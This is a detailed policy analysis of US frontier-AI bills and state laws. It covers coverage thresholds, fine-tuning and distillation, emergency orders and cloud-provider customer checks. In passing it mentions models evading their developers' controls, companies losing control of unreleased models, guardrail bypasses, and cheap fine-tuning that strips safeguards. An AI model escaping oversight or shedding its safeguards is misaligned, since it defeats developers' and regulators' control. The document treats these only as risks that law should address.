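The bill's strongest power applies to frontier developers in every tier. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict their development, deployment or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90 days. The Secretary could renew a final order only if they made a new finding. Violations could cost $10 million a day, and wilful violations would be crimes.

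It makes sense to apply this power to companies of every size, because a small company's model can be as dangerous as a large one's. But officials are less likely to hear about the danger in time if the company is small. A very large developer's verification body would have to refer an imminent risk to the Secretary within 72 hours. A small developer would have no such body, so officials would have to depend on the company's own incident reports, their own testing or a tip from the public.

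The July bill gives duties only to developers, auditors and verification bodies. A company that modifies a model is covered only if it counts as having trained a frontier model itself. Cloud providers and business users have no duties. The emergency orders are directed at developers, so an order would not by itself require a cloud provider to shut down a customer's model. Nor would it stop other firms from running an open-weight model they had already downloaded.

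The bottom tier was narrower in the Great American AI Act, the draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that a company needed more than $50 million in revenue to count as a frontier developer under the draft. The draft also required every large frontier developer to use a licensed verification body. In July the sponsors removed the revenue minimum for the basic duties and required only the very large developers to use verification bodies. More companies would therefore have had some duties, but fewer would have had to use a verification body, the most demanding duty. The frontier model rules in both versions imposed no duties on business users, and PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026) describes most deployers as outside the June draft's direct scope. A separate part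 of the June draft would have required employers to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff in which AI was a "substantial factor".

### Thresholds that can only rise

Under the July text, the Under Secretary could "increase" the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation, but could not lower them. The office would review at least every two years whether an increase was warranted. Any increase would take effect at least 180 days after publication and apply only to later obligations.

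This restriction conflicts with the bill's goal for the regulator, which is to set thresholds that cover developers whose activities present catastrophic risk and leave out the others, taking account of improvements in algorithms and hardware. Better algorithms are usually a reason to lower the compute threshold, because they let a developer reach the same ability with fewer operations. If better methods halved the necessary compute each year, a model that takes 1.2 × 10^26 operations today would take 3 × 10^25 in two years. The later model would be just as capable, but its developer would have no duties, and the Under Secretary could not change that.

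There is a reasonable case for the restriction. As in California, companies near the thresholds would know that an official could not extend the law to them. Legislators may also not want to let an agency expand its own jurisdiction. Inflation and the growth of ordinary training runs will bring in more companies over time unless somebody raises the thresholds, but this only justifies a power to raise them. Congress could protect companies from surprise by delaying any reduction for a year or two instead of prohibiting it.

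The restriction could also affect California, because S.B. 53 ties the Department of Technology's recommendations to federal definitions. If Congress enacted the July text and the Under Secretary later raised the compute threshold, the department would have reason to recommend the same change.

### What Trahan's revision changed

The revised FRONTIER Act, which Rep. Trahan summarised in November, differs most clearly from the July bill in letting more protective state laws remain in force. Trahan's office had described the July bill's preemption clause as aimed at statutes such as those of California, New York and Illinois. Under the revision, a large company would have to follow the federal rules and any stricter rules in the states where it does business.

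The revision also lost Republican support. According to Hashim and colleagues, Obernolte is not formally on the new bill, though Trahan was still talking with him in early December. They describe the revision as the least prescriptive of the three main bills because it contains no binding federal safety standards. The bill would still create a regulator in the Commerce Department, rely on independent verification organisations and let the government block dangerous models.

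For developers, the change to preemption could matter more than a change to the tiers would have. A company between the state and federal size thresholds, such as the one with $600 million in yearly revenue and modest AI spending, would still have to meet California's full duties under the revision. The July bill might have replaced those duties with the short federal list.

In July, Charlie Bullock argued in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) that the June draft was the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but that its preemption clause made it harmful on balance. The revision answers that objection but offers the industry less. A developer that might have accepted federal audits in exchange for a single national rulebook would now get the audits and could also face fifty sets of state rules.

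### The MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026. In an announcement carried by Targeted News Service, his office described the bill as providing oversight of the most advanced and most dangerous AI development. The bill requires approval before release, which Hashim and colleagues call a full licensing regime. In September, Schiff had praised the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), and wanted a law to make them "a requirement of all companies".

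Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy released an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November and a discussion draft in early December. The bill is the only bipartisan one of the three, as Maloy is a Republican. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes duties for "frontier labs" and quotes Jacobs calling the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" for state law.

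The SAFE AI draft would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before both internal and external deployment. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block an unacceptably dangerous release.

Its most unusual provision would let CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, require a developer to set and keep to limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow, or on the "inputs" to their development. Training compute is one such input, so a limit could reduce how much computing power the developer rented, but the duty would still fall on the developer, not the cloud provider. CAISI could also require a set level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

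The emergency powers in the SAFE AI draft would begin almost immediately, but most other measures would begin 18 months later. If Congress passed it in March 2027, most duties would begin in September 2028.

According to the comparison by Hashim and colleagues, both bills apply to companies that develop advanced or frontier models. The comparison lists no compute or revenue threshold for either bill and no duties for cloud providers, fine-tuners or deployers.

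The thresholds matter more in these bills than in S.B. 53, because a licensing law that covers a company unnecessarily delays its product, while a transparency law only makes it write some documents. That is an argument for a high threshold. But exempting small companies from licensing is harder to justify than exempting them from paperwork. They are usually spared because they have few staff, which has no bearing on whether their model is safe. If MONITOR exempted developers with low revenue, a start-up could release a model that Google would need permission to release. Without that exemption, a start-up with forty employees would have to go through the same approval process as Google. A compute threshold with no revenue test seems more defensible for a licensing law, provided that the regulator decides quickly.

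Senate negotiators had considered a different approach in September. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that their draft would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and overridden state AI laws. A duty of care is a general obligation to take reasonable precautions. It can fit companies of different sizes without formal tiers, because what is reasonable depends on the company and the danger. But a company may not learn exactly what the duty required until a court decides.

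### The draft from Anthropic

In October, Politico obtained a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been pitching to members of Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises the reporting. Under the draft, independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically assess frontier labs and their models. The labs could pay the evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results. Like the July FRONTIER Act, the draft would have preempted some state laws. The reported provisions apply to developers and evaluators, but not to cloud providers, fine-tuners or business users.

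Under Anthropic's draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. The FRONTIER Act uses similar numbers but also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, and autonomous conduct that would amount to murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Anthropic's draft would apparently not let the government block a model solely because it gave expert help with a nerve agent.

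Anthropic confirmed the draft, and a spokesperson said it reflected proposals the company had promoted since June, calling them "sensible policies". In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than today.

The first criticism is well supported, at least regarding the grounds for blocking a model. The second also applies to the July FRONTIER Act, because the bill would make its emergency orders the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. Any law that defines when the government may act also helps to limit when it can, so the effect of such a law depends on how much officials can already do without it.

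### Whom the White House binds in practice

Under the voluntary framework in President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, certain frontier developers share models with the government before release so that agencies can look for risks to national security and cybersecurity. The order does not require any company to submit a model. Mills (2026), in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*, notes that it explicitly rules out mandatory licensing before release.

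Agreements with CAISI are also voluntary. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first ones in August 2024 with CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, and agreed to give it access to major new models before and after release. A developer that has not signed an agreement does not have to give CAISI this access, however much compute it uses. The White House's AI task force, the SI Force, set the end-of-December deadline for hiring outside auditors, but that accord is also nonbinding.

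Hashim and colleagues write that MONITOR's approval requirement would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. If they are right, the largest developers already act as though they need permission to release a model, but this is a brief remark by journalists and not a study of how companies behave.

According to Mills, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter in June requiring export licences for its Mythos and Fable models, after researchers found that users could bypass the models' safety guardrails. It was the first time the United States had applied export controls directly to a model's parameters. Export lawyers call this an "is-informed" letter, because it informs a company that it needs a licence for a particular item.

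The letter imposed a legal duty, since exporting without a required licence breaks federal law. No compute threshold or revenue test determined who received it, and other developers had the same duty only if they received their own letters. An export control is a poor substitute for a safety rule because a company can still train the model and use it domestically. But the company can lose its foreign customers, and every other developer now knows that Commerce is willing to use this power. That makes it harder for them to refuse a government invitation to share a model "voluntarily".

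Officials can apply this kind of pressure quickly. Bullock says the administration's attitude changed markedly in April, when Anthropic announced Mythos and its unprecedented cyber capabilities. The executive order and the export letter both followed by June. No bill introduced since then has become law.

The approach is weak because it depends on cooperation. The letter that ARI signed calls the companies' commitments "only voluntary" and says companies have not been fully transparent about losing control of unreleased models. Informal pressure also works best on companies that officials already know and that have a lot to lose. A new developer with no foreign customers and no government contracts has much less reason to cooperate.

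The companies have their own reasons to prefer a statute. A company that gives in to informal pressure gets no hearing and usually has no written decision to appeal. Under the July FRONTIER Act, a developer could challenge an emergency order at an expedited hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify it, and then go to court. The Act would also have made those orders the only means of restricting a model for imminent catastrophic risk, which might have prevented Commerce from using export licences for that purpose.

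### A start-up under each set of rules

A hypothetical independent start-up in California has earned $20 million since it opened two years ago. It has spent $2 billion on AI development and trained a general-purpose model with 3 × 10^26 operations. The training run alone would have cost about $420 million at the chip speed and price assumed earlier for the 300-billion-parameter model. The company now wants to sell access to its model.

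| Rules | Status of the start-up | Main consequences |
|---|---|---|
| S.B. 53 | Frontier developer, but not large | Short report at release; incident reports within 15 days; no civil penalty under the act |
| June federal draft | Not covered | None under the frontier developer rules |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Frontier developer, but not large | Transparency report; incident reports within 72 hours; penalties of up to $1 million a day; emergency orders |
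| MONITOR Act | Covered if compute alone decides | Approval before release |
| SAFE AI draft | Covered if compute alone decides | Government standards and testing, including before internal use |
| Anthropic's draft | Covered if compute alone decides | Periodic outside evaluation |
| White House practice | No duty unless it signs an agreement or receives an order or letter | May volunteer its model for testing |

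Under the FRONTIER Act, the start-up avoids the safety framework, the yearly audit and registration only because its revenue is $30 million short. It has spent twice the amount required for the large tier, and its model is well above the compute threshold. The spending test is most useful for identifying companies that are building powerful models before they have many customers, but the revenue test exempts some of them.

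As with S.B. 53, the cost of compliance is a weak reason to spare a company that can spend so much on AI. It would be better to delete the revenue test from the large tier and keep only the $1 billion spending test. Replacing "both" with "either" would not be a good fix, because a company with modest AI spending would then count as large once it earned $50 million.

If the start-up had earned $20 million in each of the past three years, its 36-month revenue would be $60 million and it would be a large frontier developer under the July bill. A company's status depends on its figures on the first day of each month, so a growing company could become a large frontier developer between one model and the next. It would then have to publish a framework and register within 90 days or by one year after the act became law, whichever was later. With revenue of $20 million a year, the start-up would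 still be $480 million below California's annual threshold.

Suppose a retailer with $10 billion in yearly revenue buys the start-up outright. California would count the retailer's revenue, so the start-up would become a large frontier developer even if its model had not changed. Under the July FRONTIER Act, the outcome could depend on whether the retailer held the shares itself or through a holding company.

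## Covering those who fine-tune or distil another company's model

Many companies build on a model that another company has trained, because this is far cheaper than training their own from scratch. Whether they count as frontier developers depends on how the law treats the original developer's computing operations, and the current wording of the California and New York laws is unclear on this point.

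### Why the company that changes a model might need duties

A developer's safety tests describe the model as it was when it was tested. If another company then trains it further on virology papers, or on examples that teach it to stop refusing dangerous requests, the published results no longer describe the model people are using. Only that company can be sure of knowing about the change.

*More on SB 53*, a post in the newsletter *Out of Control* written while the bill was before the Legislature, points out that the original developer may never learn that someone has modified its model. With an open-weight model, the modifier may even be anonymous. The post concludes that original developers should not be held responsible for other people's changes. That seems fair, but if the modifier has no duties either, nobody has to test the modified model.

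A law that binds only companies that train models from scratch also gives companies a reason to fine-tune someone else's model instead. Curl (2025), in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, warns that application developers such as Cursor (coding tools) and Harvey (legal software) could fine-tune open-weight models and offer the results, at or near the frontier, while staying outside S.B. 53.

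Slater (2026), in *Supporting Openness & Safety*, observes that many proposals assume one company makes a product, controls its distribution and can govern what happens downstream. Open-source development often doesn't work that way. Slater wants to protect openness from badly fitting rules, but the observation is also a reason not to rely on the first developer alone.

### Why most companies that fine-tune are poor targets

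Most fine-tuning is nothing like retraining a model on virology. Take the model with 300 billion parameters from earlier, which needed 1.08 × 10^26 operations, and suppose its developer publishes the parameters. A hotel-booking company trains it further on 100 million tokens of customer-service transcripts, or about 75 million words. By the usual formula, this takes

6 × (3 × 10^11) × (1 × 10^8) = 1.8 × 10^20 operations

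This is less than two millionths of the compute used in the original training, and it costs about $250 at the chip speed and price assumed earlier. After the fine-tuning, the model can answer questions about the refund policy. A framework for managing the risk of biological weapons would cost the company far more than the fine-tuning, and the state would learn almost nothing from it.

A law that treated light fine-tuning as frontier development could bind many companies. *More on SB 53* cites a figure of about 9,100 American companies with sales above $500 million in 2024, including banks, hospital systems and retailers. Under such a law, any of them could become a large frontier developer after an afternoon of fine-tuning.

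These companies also often lack the information they would need to comply. Curl notes that developers don't always disclose their training compute, so a business may be unable to tell whether the model it downloaded was trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the state may not know either.

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) notes that two models that differ by a little fine-tuning will often, though not always, behave alike, so separate paperwork for each would be mostly redundant. The paper suggests that policymakers could regulate developers or "model families" instead of individual models, but leaves the practical details to others. A family rule is easy to apply when one company makes all the versions. It is much harder to apply when a Chinese laboratory made the first version and many unrelated people made the rest, because someone must still be responsible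 for each version.

The case for covering the customer is even weaker for closed models. Some developers have sold fine-tuning as a service, in which the customer supplies the examples and the developer trains the model on its own servers. The developer can then test the result itself.

These objections are convincing for the booking company but weak for a company that spends $50 million retraining someone else's model. That company has engineers who understand what they changed, and it can afford to test the result. It is hard to write a rule that separates the two kinds of company.

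### Thresholds for the size of the change

S.B. 1047 set a separate threshold for fine-tuning. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) analyses the June 2024 version of the bill. Under that version, a company that fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations created a new covered model and took on a developer's duties. With fewer operations, the result was a "covered model derivative", and the original developer stayed responsible for it. Copies that someone had connected to tools, or stripped of safeguards without fine-tuning, were also derivatives, however much work the change took.

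The version that reached Governor Newsom added a condition that the fine-tuning also cost more than $10 million. At the prices assumed here, 3 × 10^25 operations cost about $42 million, so the condition would have mattered only once computing prices fell to about a quarter of that level.

A fixed amount is a sensible test because a company knows how much computing power it has bought. The booking company would have needed more than 100,000 times as much computing power to reach the threshold. But the clause applied only if the starting model was a covered model, so a company could take a model just below 10^26 operations and add a lot of training without triggering it. The original developer would also have kept some responsibility for a $40 million modification it might never have seen.

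The European Union uses a relative test. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes a provider of that model if the modification uses more than about one third of the original training compute. Its documentation duties cover only the modification. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the guidelines substitute one third of the relevant legal threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for models in the EU's highest-risk class. This substitute addresses the missing information that Curl describes, and the American texts have no equivalent.

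A relative test works badly for the largest models, however. If the original took 3 × 10^26 operations to train, a modifier could use just under 10^26 more, at a cost of about $140 million, without becoming a provider. Someone who starts from a small model can pass the one-third mark on a modest budget. The amount of new training is probably a better sign of how much a company has changed a model than its ratio to the original training, though neither is a good measure of danger. A few hundred dollars of fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards, and no plausible compute threshold would cover that.

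### Whether S.B. 53 covers a company like Airbnb

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) has no separate threshold for fine-tuning. Its 10^26 count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model's better attempts at tasks) or other material modifications that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". The bill does not specify whether the preceding model must be the developer's own.

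Curl's example is Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models extensively and has far more than $500 million in revenue. Curl writes that Airbnb might technically qualify as a frontier developer if it fine-tuned Qwen for customer service.

For the Qwen models available when Curl wrote, the answer was probably no on any reading. Alibaba did not publish the training compute, but the largest general-purpose model in the open-weight Qwen3 family had 22 billion active parameters and 36 trillion training tokens, which gives an estimate of about 4.8 × 10^24 operations, a twentieth of the 10^26 threshold. The example applies only to an open-weight model that is already above that threshold. Training runs keep growing, so companies need an answer before such models become common.

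On the cumulative reading, Airbnb would be covered. A model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train is a frontier model, the fine-tuned version is still one, and Airbnb trained that version. Curl thinks the statute "seems to say yes" to counting the original compute. A reader's comment under *More on SB 53* likewise asks why the original run would not count for someone who fine-tunes. The Future of Privacy Forum also describes the threshold as cumulative, though its summary does not address whether several companies' operations are counted together. The act also requires courts to construe it liberally.

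On the own-compute reading, Airbnb would not be covered. A frontier developer is someone who has trained a frontier model for which "the person has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold, and Airbnb used $250 worth. *More on SB 53* relies on the quoted words to conclude that companies that fine-tune someone else's model have no obligations. The sentence about later fine-tuning then has the narrower purpose of stopping one company from splitting its own work into stages. A developer that spends 9 × 10^25 operations on a first run and 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning has trained a frontier model, even though neither stage reaches the threshold.

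The own-compute reading is the better one. If the original developer's operations counted as the modifier's, the words about what "the person has used" would be nearly redundant. The reading also fits the aim, stated in the act's findings, of not burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, and the act's instruction that the definition should in future fit developers "who are themselves at the frontier". The state's best reply is that the definition of a frontier developer refers back to the technical specifications for a frontier model, which include the original run. That argument is possible, but to accept it a court would have to find that Airbnb "used" the chips in Alibaba's data centres, perhaps before Airbnb knew about the model.

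This reading leaves a serious gap in the rules. Suppose one company trains a model with 6 × 10^25 operations and publishes it, and a second company trains it further with another 6 × 10^25. The resulting model took 1.2 × 10^26 operations, so it is a frontier model. But neither company used more than 10^26, so the model has no frontier developer, and nobody has to publish a report on it or tell the state about an incident. A longer chain of companies could produce a much larger model that also has no frontier developer.

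If a court adopted the cumulative reading, Airbnb would have to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. It might also have to publish a transparency report. Developers must do so when they make a model available to a third party for use, and it is unclear whether guests who type questions into a help page are using the model in that sense.

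New York's amended act, as published by the State Senate, has the same sentence about modifications to "a preceding foundation model", so the puzzle arises there too. A wrong guess could cost more in New York, where the maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

### The same problem in the FRONTIER Act

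The July text of the FRONTIER Act also counts what "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model", but it leaves out California's words about what the person has used or intends to use. In the U.S. House text, a frontier developer is an entity that has trained a frontier model "using a quantity of computing power" that meets the specification. Airbnb could still argue that it did not use that quantity, but the argument would be weaker than in California.

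The consequences for small companies would also be worse than in California, because the FRONTIER Act's penalties apply to developers of every size. On the cumulative reading, a software firm with six employees could become a frontier developer by spending $250. Airbnb would be in the same tier unless it had spent at least $1 billion on AI in the past 36 months.

The bill requires the new Under Secretary to write criteria for a "substantial modification" within 180 days. It defines the term as a significant change in how a model is deployed, such as publishing its parameters or adding a feature. The criteria would therefore help decide when an existing frontier developer has to make new disclosures, but not whether a firm that fine-tunes a model is a developer. Congress could fix this with one sentence about whose operations count, and it should do so before the wording spreads further.

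### No official answer yet

California has not settled which reading applies. The California Department of Technology's web page for the yearly review of definitions, *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, only repeats the statutory wording. The department accepted public comments until 1 June 2026. Recommendations are due in January, and in August the entry in the state's register of agency reports, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, still listed none as filed.

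The department can only recommend changes to the definition, although Curl writes that it can make them. The attorney general could say sooner how the office interprets the act. Such a statement would not bind a court, but it would matter a great deal to companies because only the attorney general can sue for the civil penalty.

Curl proposes counting cumulative compute but limiting "frontier developer" to companies with a substantial AI development business, so that the law covers Google and Microsoft but not Airbnb. This would remove the most absurd cases. But coverage would depend on the kind of company that changed the model rather than the size of the change. Covering Microsoft for teaching a model its refund policy would do little harm, because Microsoft already has a safety framework. Exempting a bank that spent $60 million retraining a frontier model would be harder to defend.

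### Cursor's Composer models

Cursor has gone further than most companies in retraining another company's model. In March 2026 it launched a coding model called Composer 2. Reports then emerged that Composer 2 was built on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and Moonshot confirmed this in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces. Cursor had a commercial agreement to work through Fireworks AI, which hosts tools for training and running models. At least three companies therefore helped produce the model, and outsiders learned which model it was based on only after its launch.

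Cursor made substantial changes to Kimi K2.5. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, it first trained the model further on a large dataset of code. It then used reinforcement learning in a simulated version of its own coding tool, rewarding brief and elegant output as well as success. Cursor used the same method for Composer 2.5, released in May.

In a post quoted by Digital Applied (2026), Cursor's Lee Robinson said that the base model accounted for only about a quarter of Composer 2's compute. For Composer 2.5, Cursor puts its own share of the compute at 85 percent, according to The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks*. BestHub's *Cursor Returns with Composer 2.5* describes a chart that divides the other 15 percent equally between Kimi K2 and the additional training that turned it into Kimi K2.5.

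Moonshot's published figures make it possible to turn these shares into totals. Kimi K2 has 32 billion active parameters, and Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens. Kimi K2.5 added about 15 trillion more.

Kimi K2: 6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (1.55 × 10^13) ≈ 3.0 × 10^24

Added for Kimi K2.5: 6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) ≈ 2.9 × 10^24

The two amounts are almost equal, as they are in Cursor's chart, which is some evidence that the estimate is about right. Together they come to 5.9 × 10^24 operations. If this was a quarter of Composer 2's total and 15 percent of Composer 2.5's, the totals were about 2.4 × 10^25 and 3.9 × 10^25 operations.

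| Model | From Kimi | Added by Cursor | Total | Share of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2 | 5.9 × 10^24 | 1.8 × 10^25 | 2.3 × 10^25 | 23% |
| Composer 2.5 | 5.9 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 3.9 × 10^25 | 39% |

These figures are rough because they leave out Moonshot's own reinforcement learning, and because Cursor may have measured its shares in chip-hours or money instead of operations. Still, the true total for Composer 2.5 would have to be more than two and a half times the estimate to reach the threshold.

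So Composer 2.5 is probably not a frontier model under S.B. 53. Curl worried that Cursor would escape the law unless California counted cumulative compute, but on these figures it escapes either way. S.B. 1047 would not have covered it either. Cursor's added training slightly exceeded 3 × 10^25 operations, but the fine-tuning clause applied only to covered models, and Kimi K2.5 was far too small to be one. Cursor far exceeds the threshold in the EU guideline, because it added more than five times the original compute. The model's total compute is also above the 10^25 operations at which the EU's heaviest duties begin.

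The Decoder reports that Composer 2.5 matches Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on two coding benchmarks, at a fraction of their price. Coding benchmarks do not measure whether a model could help cause a catastrophe, and Cursor trained Composer 2.5 for a narrow purpose. But coding skill is closely related to skill at cyberattacks, one of the risks S.B. 53 lists.

Composer may not stay below the threshold for long. On these estimates, Cursor's own training nearly doubled between March and May. Two more increases of that size would bring its own share to about 1.2 × 10^26 operations, making Cursor a frontier developer on either reading. It would probably also be a large frontier developer, since Digital Applied puts its annualised revenue above $1 billion in November 2025. The dispute over whose operations count would matter to Cursor only while its own training was between about 9.4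 × 10^25 and 10^26 operations. Switching to a much larger open-weight base would make that range far wider.

### A floor for the modifier's own compute

The rules give quite different results depending on the sizes of the starting model and the modification. This table shows whether a company that changes a model that another company trained becomes a developer or, in Europe, a provider.

| Starting model and added training | S.B. 1047 fine-tuning clause | S.B. 53, cumulative | S.B. 53, own compute | EU one-third guideline |
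|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^26, then 2 × 10^20 (customer service) | No | Yes | No | No |
| 2 × 10^26, then 5 × 10^25 (heavy retraining) | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| 6 × 10^25, then 6 × 10^25 (equal halves) | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| 5.9 × 10^24, then 3.3 × 10^25 (Composer 2.5) | No | No | No | Yes |

A better American rule would combine two of these ideas. It would count everyone's operations to decide whether the finished model is a frontier model, but treat the modifier as a frontier developer only if the modifier's own share passed a floor, perhaps 10^25 operations. That much computing costs about $14 million at the prices assumed here, so no retailer would reach the floor by accident. The rule would leave out the customer-service bot and cover both the heavy retraining and the equal halves. Composer 2.5 would stay outside because its total is below the 10^26 threshold, but where to set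 that threshold is a separate question from how to treat modifiers.

The rule would also do fairly well on the factors that California's Department of Technology has to weigh. A company can predict its own compute before it starts, and most companies would need no further calculation because they would be far below the floor. Only the few above it would need to estimate the original developer's compute, and the law could supply a default figure, as the EU's guidelines do.

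### Distillation

Distillation is harder to fit into these rules because the new model (the student) is separate from the original (the teacher). Under S.B. 53, the teacher's training compute most likely does not count towards the student's, since the student is not a modified version of the teacher.

If a company uses the 300-billion-parameter model's answers to train a student with 60 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens, the training takes 7.2 × 10^24 operations and costs about $10 million. Generating a trillion of those tokens with the teacher would add about 6 × 10^23 operations, bringing the total to about 8 percent of the threshold. The student would be a frontier model only if the law also counted the teacher's own training run.

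Curl suggests that California may need to do this, but admits that it would blur the line between models. Without limits, it would also cover far too much. A company that trained a small spam filter on a chatbot's answers would be treated as having used more than 10^26 operations, and so might anyone whose training data included web pages written by a frontier model.

The first version of New York's RAISE Act was more careful. It treated a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model too if the distilled model's compute cost more than $5 million. The definition in the New York State Senate's text covered supervised learning (training on examples of the desired answers) that used a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one "with similar or equivalent capabilities". The spam filter would have failed both the cost and capability tests, while the $10 million student would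 have met the cost test and might well have met the capability test.

The definition of distillation required the student model to be smaller than its teacher, so it left out students of the same size. A company that used the teacher only to score the student's attempts could also have argued that this was reinforcement learning, not supervised learning, and so fell outside the definition. The clause would have covered fewer companies than it seems to, because the main duties applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute. A start-up that spent $10 million on one distilled model would have had a frontier model but none of those duties.

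The clause mattered most for large developers that distil their own models. A developer that trains a large teacher and sells only a small student is still a frontier developer under S.B. 53 because of the teacher, so Curl overstates the gap in warning that it could bypass the law this way. A large frontier developer's safety framework must cover the teacher, including its internal use and the security of its parameters. But the student, which is the model customers use, needs no transparency report at release, and the developer does not have to report incidents that involve only the student. California encourages reports about such models but does not require them.

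New York removed the distillation clause when it adopted California's definitions in March 2026. Both states would do well to bring it back, at least for developers that distil their own frontier models. These developers know how much compute went into both models and have already tested the teacher model, so they wouldn't struggle to trace a model's origins as a company like Airbnb would.

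## Covering cloud providers

The three state frontier laws place no duties on cloud providers, and neither do the main bills in Congress. Yet a cloud provider can learn about a frontier model before anyone else outside the developer, because the developer has to order the chips long before it has anything to release. In 2023 and 2024 the Biden administration, five senators and California's legislature all tried to make use of this early knowledge, but none of their measures is in force now. Today cloud companies are bound by export controls, which depend far more on where a customer is headquartered than on what it is building.

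### The case for checking customers

In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, an early and detailed proposal, Egan and Heim (2023) argued that the government should impose a know-your-customer duty on cloud providers, limited to their largest AI customers.

The scheme would involve few companies. Egan and Heim name Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Oracle and Nvidia as examples of providers with the most advanced machines, and in 2023 they expected only a handful of models to cross a threshold set at the level of GPT-4. A frontier training run also needs thousands of chips with fast connections between them, which nobody can get anonymously with a credit card. An order worth tens of millions of dollars usually goes through a sales team, which wants to know that the customer can pay.

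The provider can also estimate how much computing each customer has done, because it bills by the hour:

operations = chips × hours × 3,600 × operations per second per chip

A bill for 50,000 chips over 1,500 hours implies 1.08 × 10^26 operations for the 300-billion-parameter model at the chip speed assumed earlier, which matches the developer's own figure. Egan and Heim suggest warnings when a customer reaches 50 and 80 percent of the threshold. In this example, the warnings would come after about 29 and 46 days, and the customer would cross the threshold of 10^26 operations on day 58. The provider would then cut off access if it had still not established who the customer was.

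This power to cut customers off is the biggest advantage of regulating the cloud. A provider can switch off a rented chip at any time, but a government cannot get back a chip it has let leave the country. For this reason Egan and Heim opposed a blanket ban on Chinese cloud customers and preferred to watch them and restrict the dangerous ones. A ban would also give China more reason to build its own chips, and American companies would lose the business.

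Customer checks would be most useful for finding developers that nobody knows about. S.B. 53 relies on developers to report themselves, so California might not find out about a company that trained a frontier model in secret unless a cloud provider reported it. The checks would add much less for OpenAI or Anthropic, whose training runs are already known. They would add nothing for a company that trains on its own machines, as Google does, unless the law also covered in-house computing. Egan and Heim were open to covering it but thought this would probably need new legal authority.

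Advocates of controlling cloud access now mostly want to keep American computing power from China. FDD Action, the advocacy arm of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, endorsed the bill in *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The endorsement calls cloud access a "dangerous loophole" that lets foreign adversaries use chips they are barred from buying. This argument would justify checks on Chinese customers but not on American start-ups.

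### Privacy, foreign rivals and duties without knowledge

Most cloud customers have nothing to do with frontier AI. They include newspapers, doctors and political dissidents, some of whom have good reasons not to hand over their names, addresses and payment details for a government to inspect. Egan and Heim answer that their scheme would apply only at the scale of a frontier training run, and that it would use billing records without looking at a customer's code or data. This reply is convincing for a scheme limited to customers who spend millions of dollars, but not for one that covers every foreign customer, as two of the American proposals did.

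Banking shows how expensive broad customer checks can become. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that US financial companies spent $40.7 billion on financial-crime compliance in 2022. Broad checks also encourage unfair refusals. A bank can be fined heavily for missing a criminal but rarely pays anything for turning away an honest charity, so some banks have closed accounts that merely looked risky. Cloud providers would have the same incentive to turn away customers who look risky.

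Large AI developers have a different privacy concern, which is that their cloud provider may also be their competitor. If Google had to ask each large customer what it was training, it would learn its rivals' plans. The law could reduce this problem by having customers explain their plans directly to the government, so that the provider reported only the customer's identity and the amount of computing.

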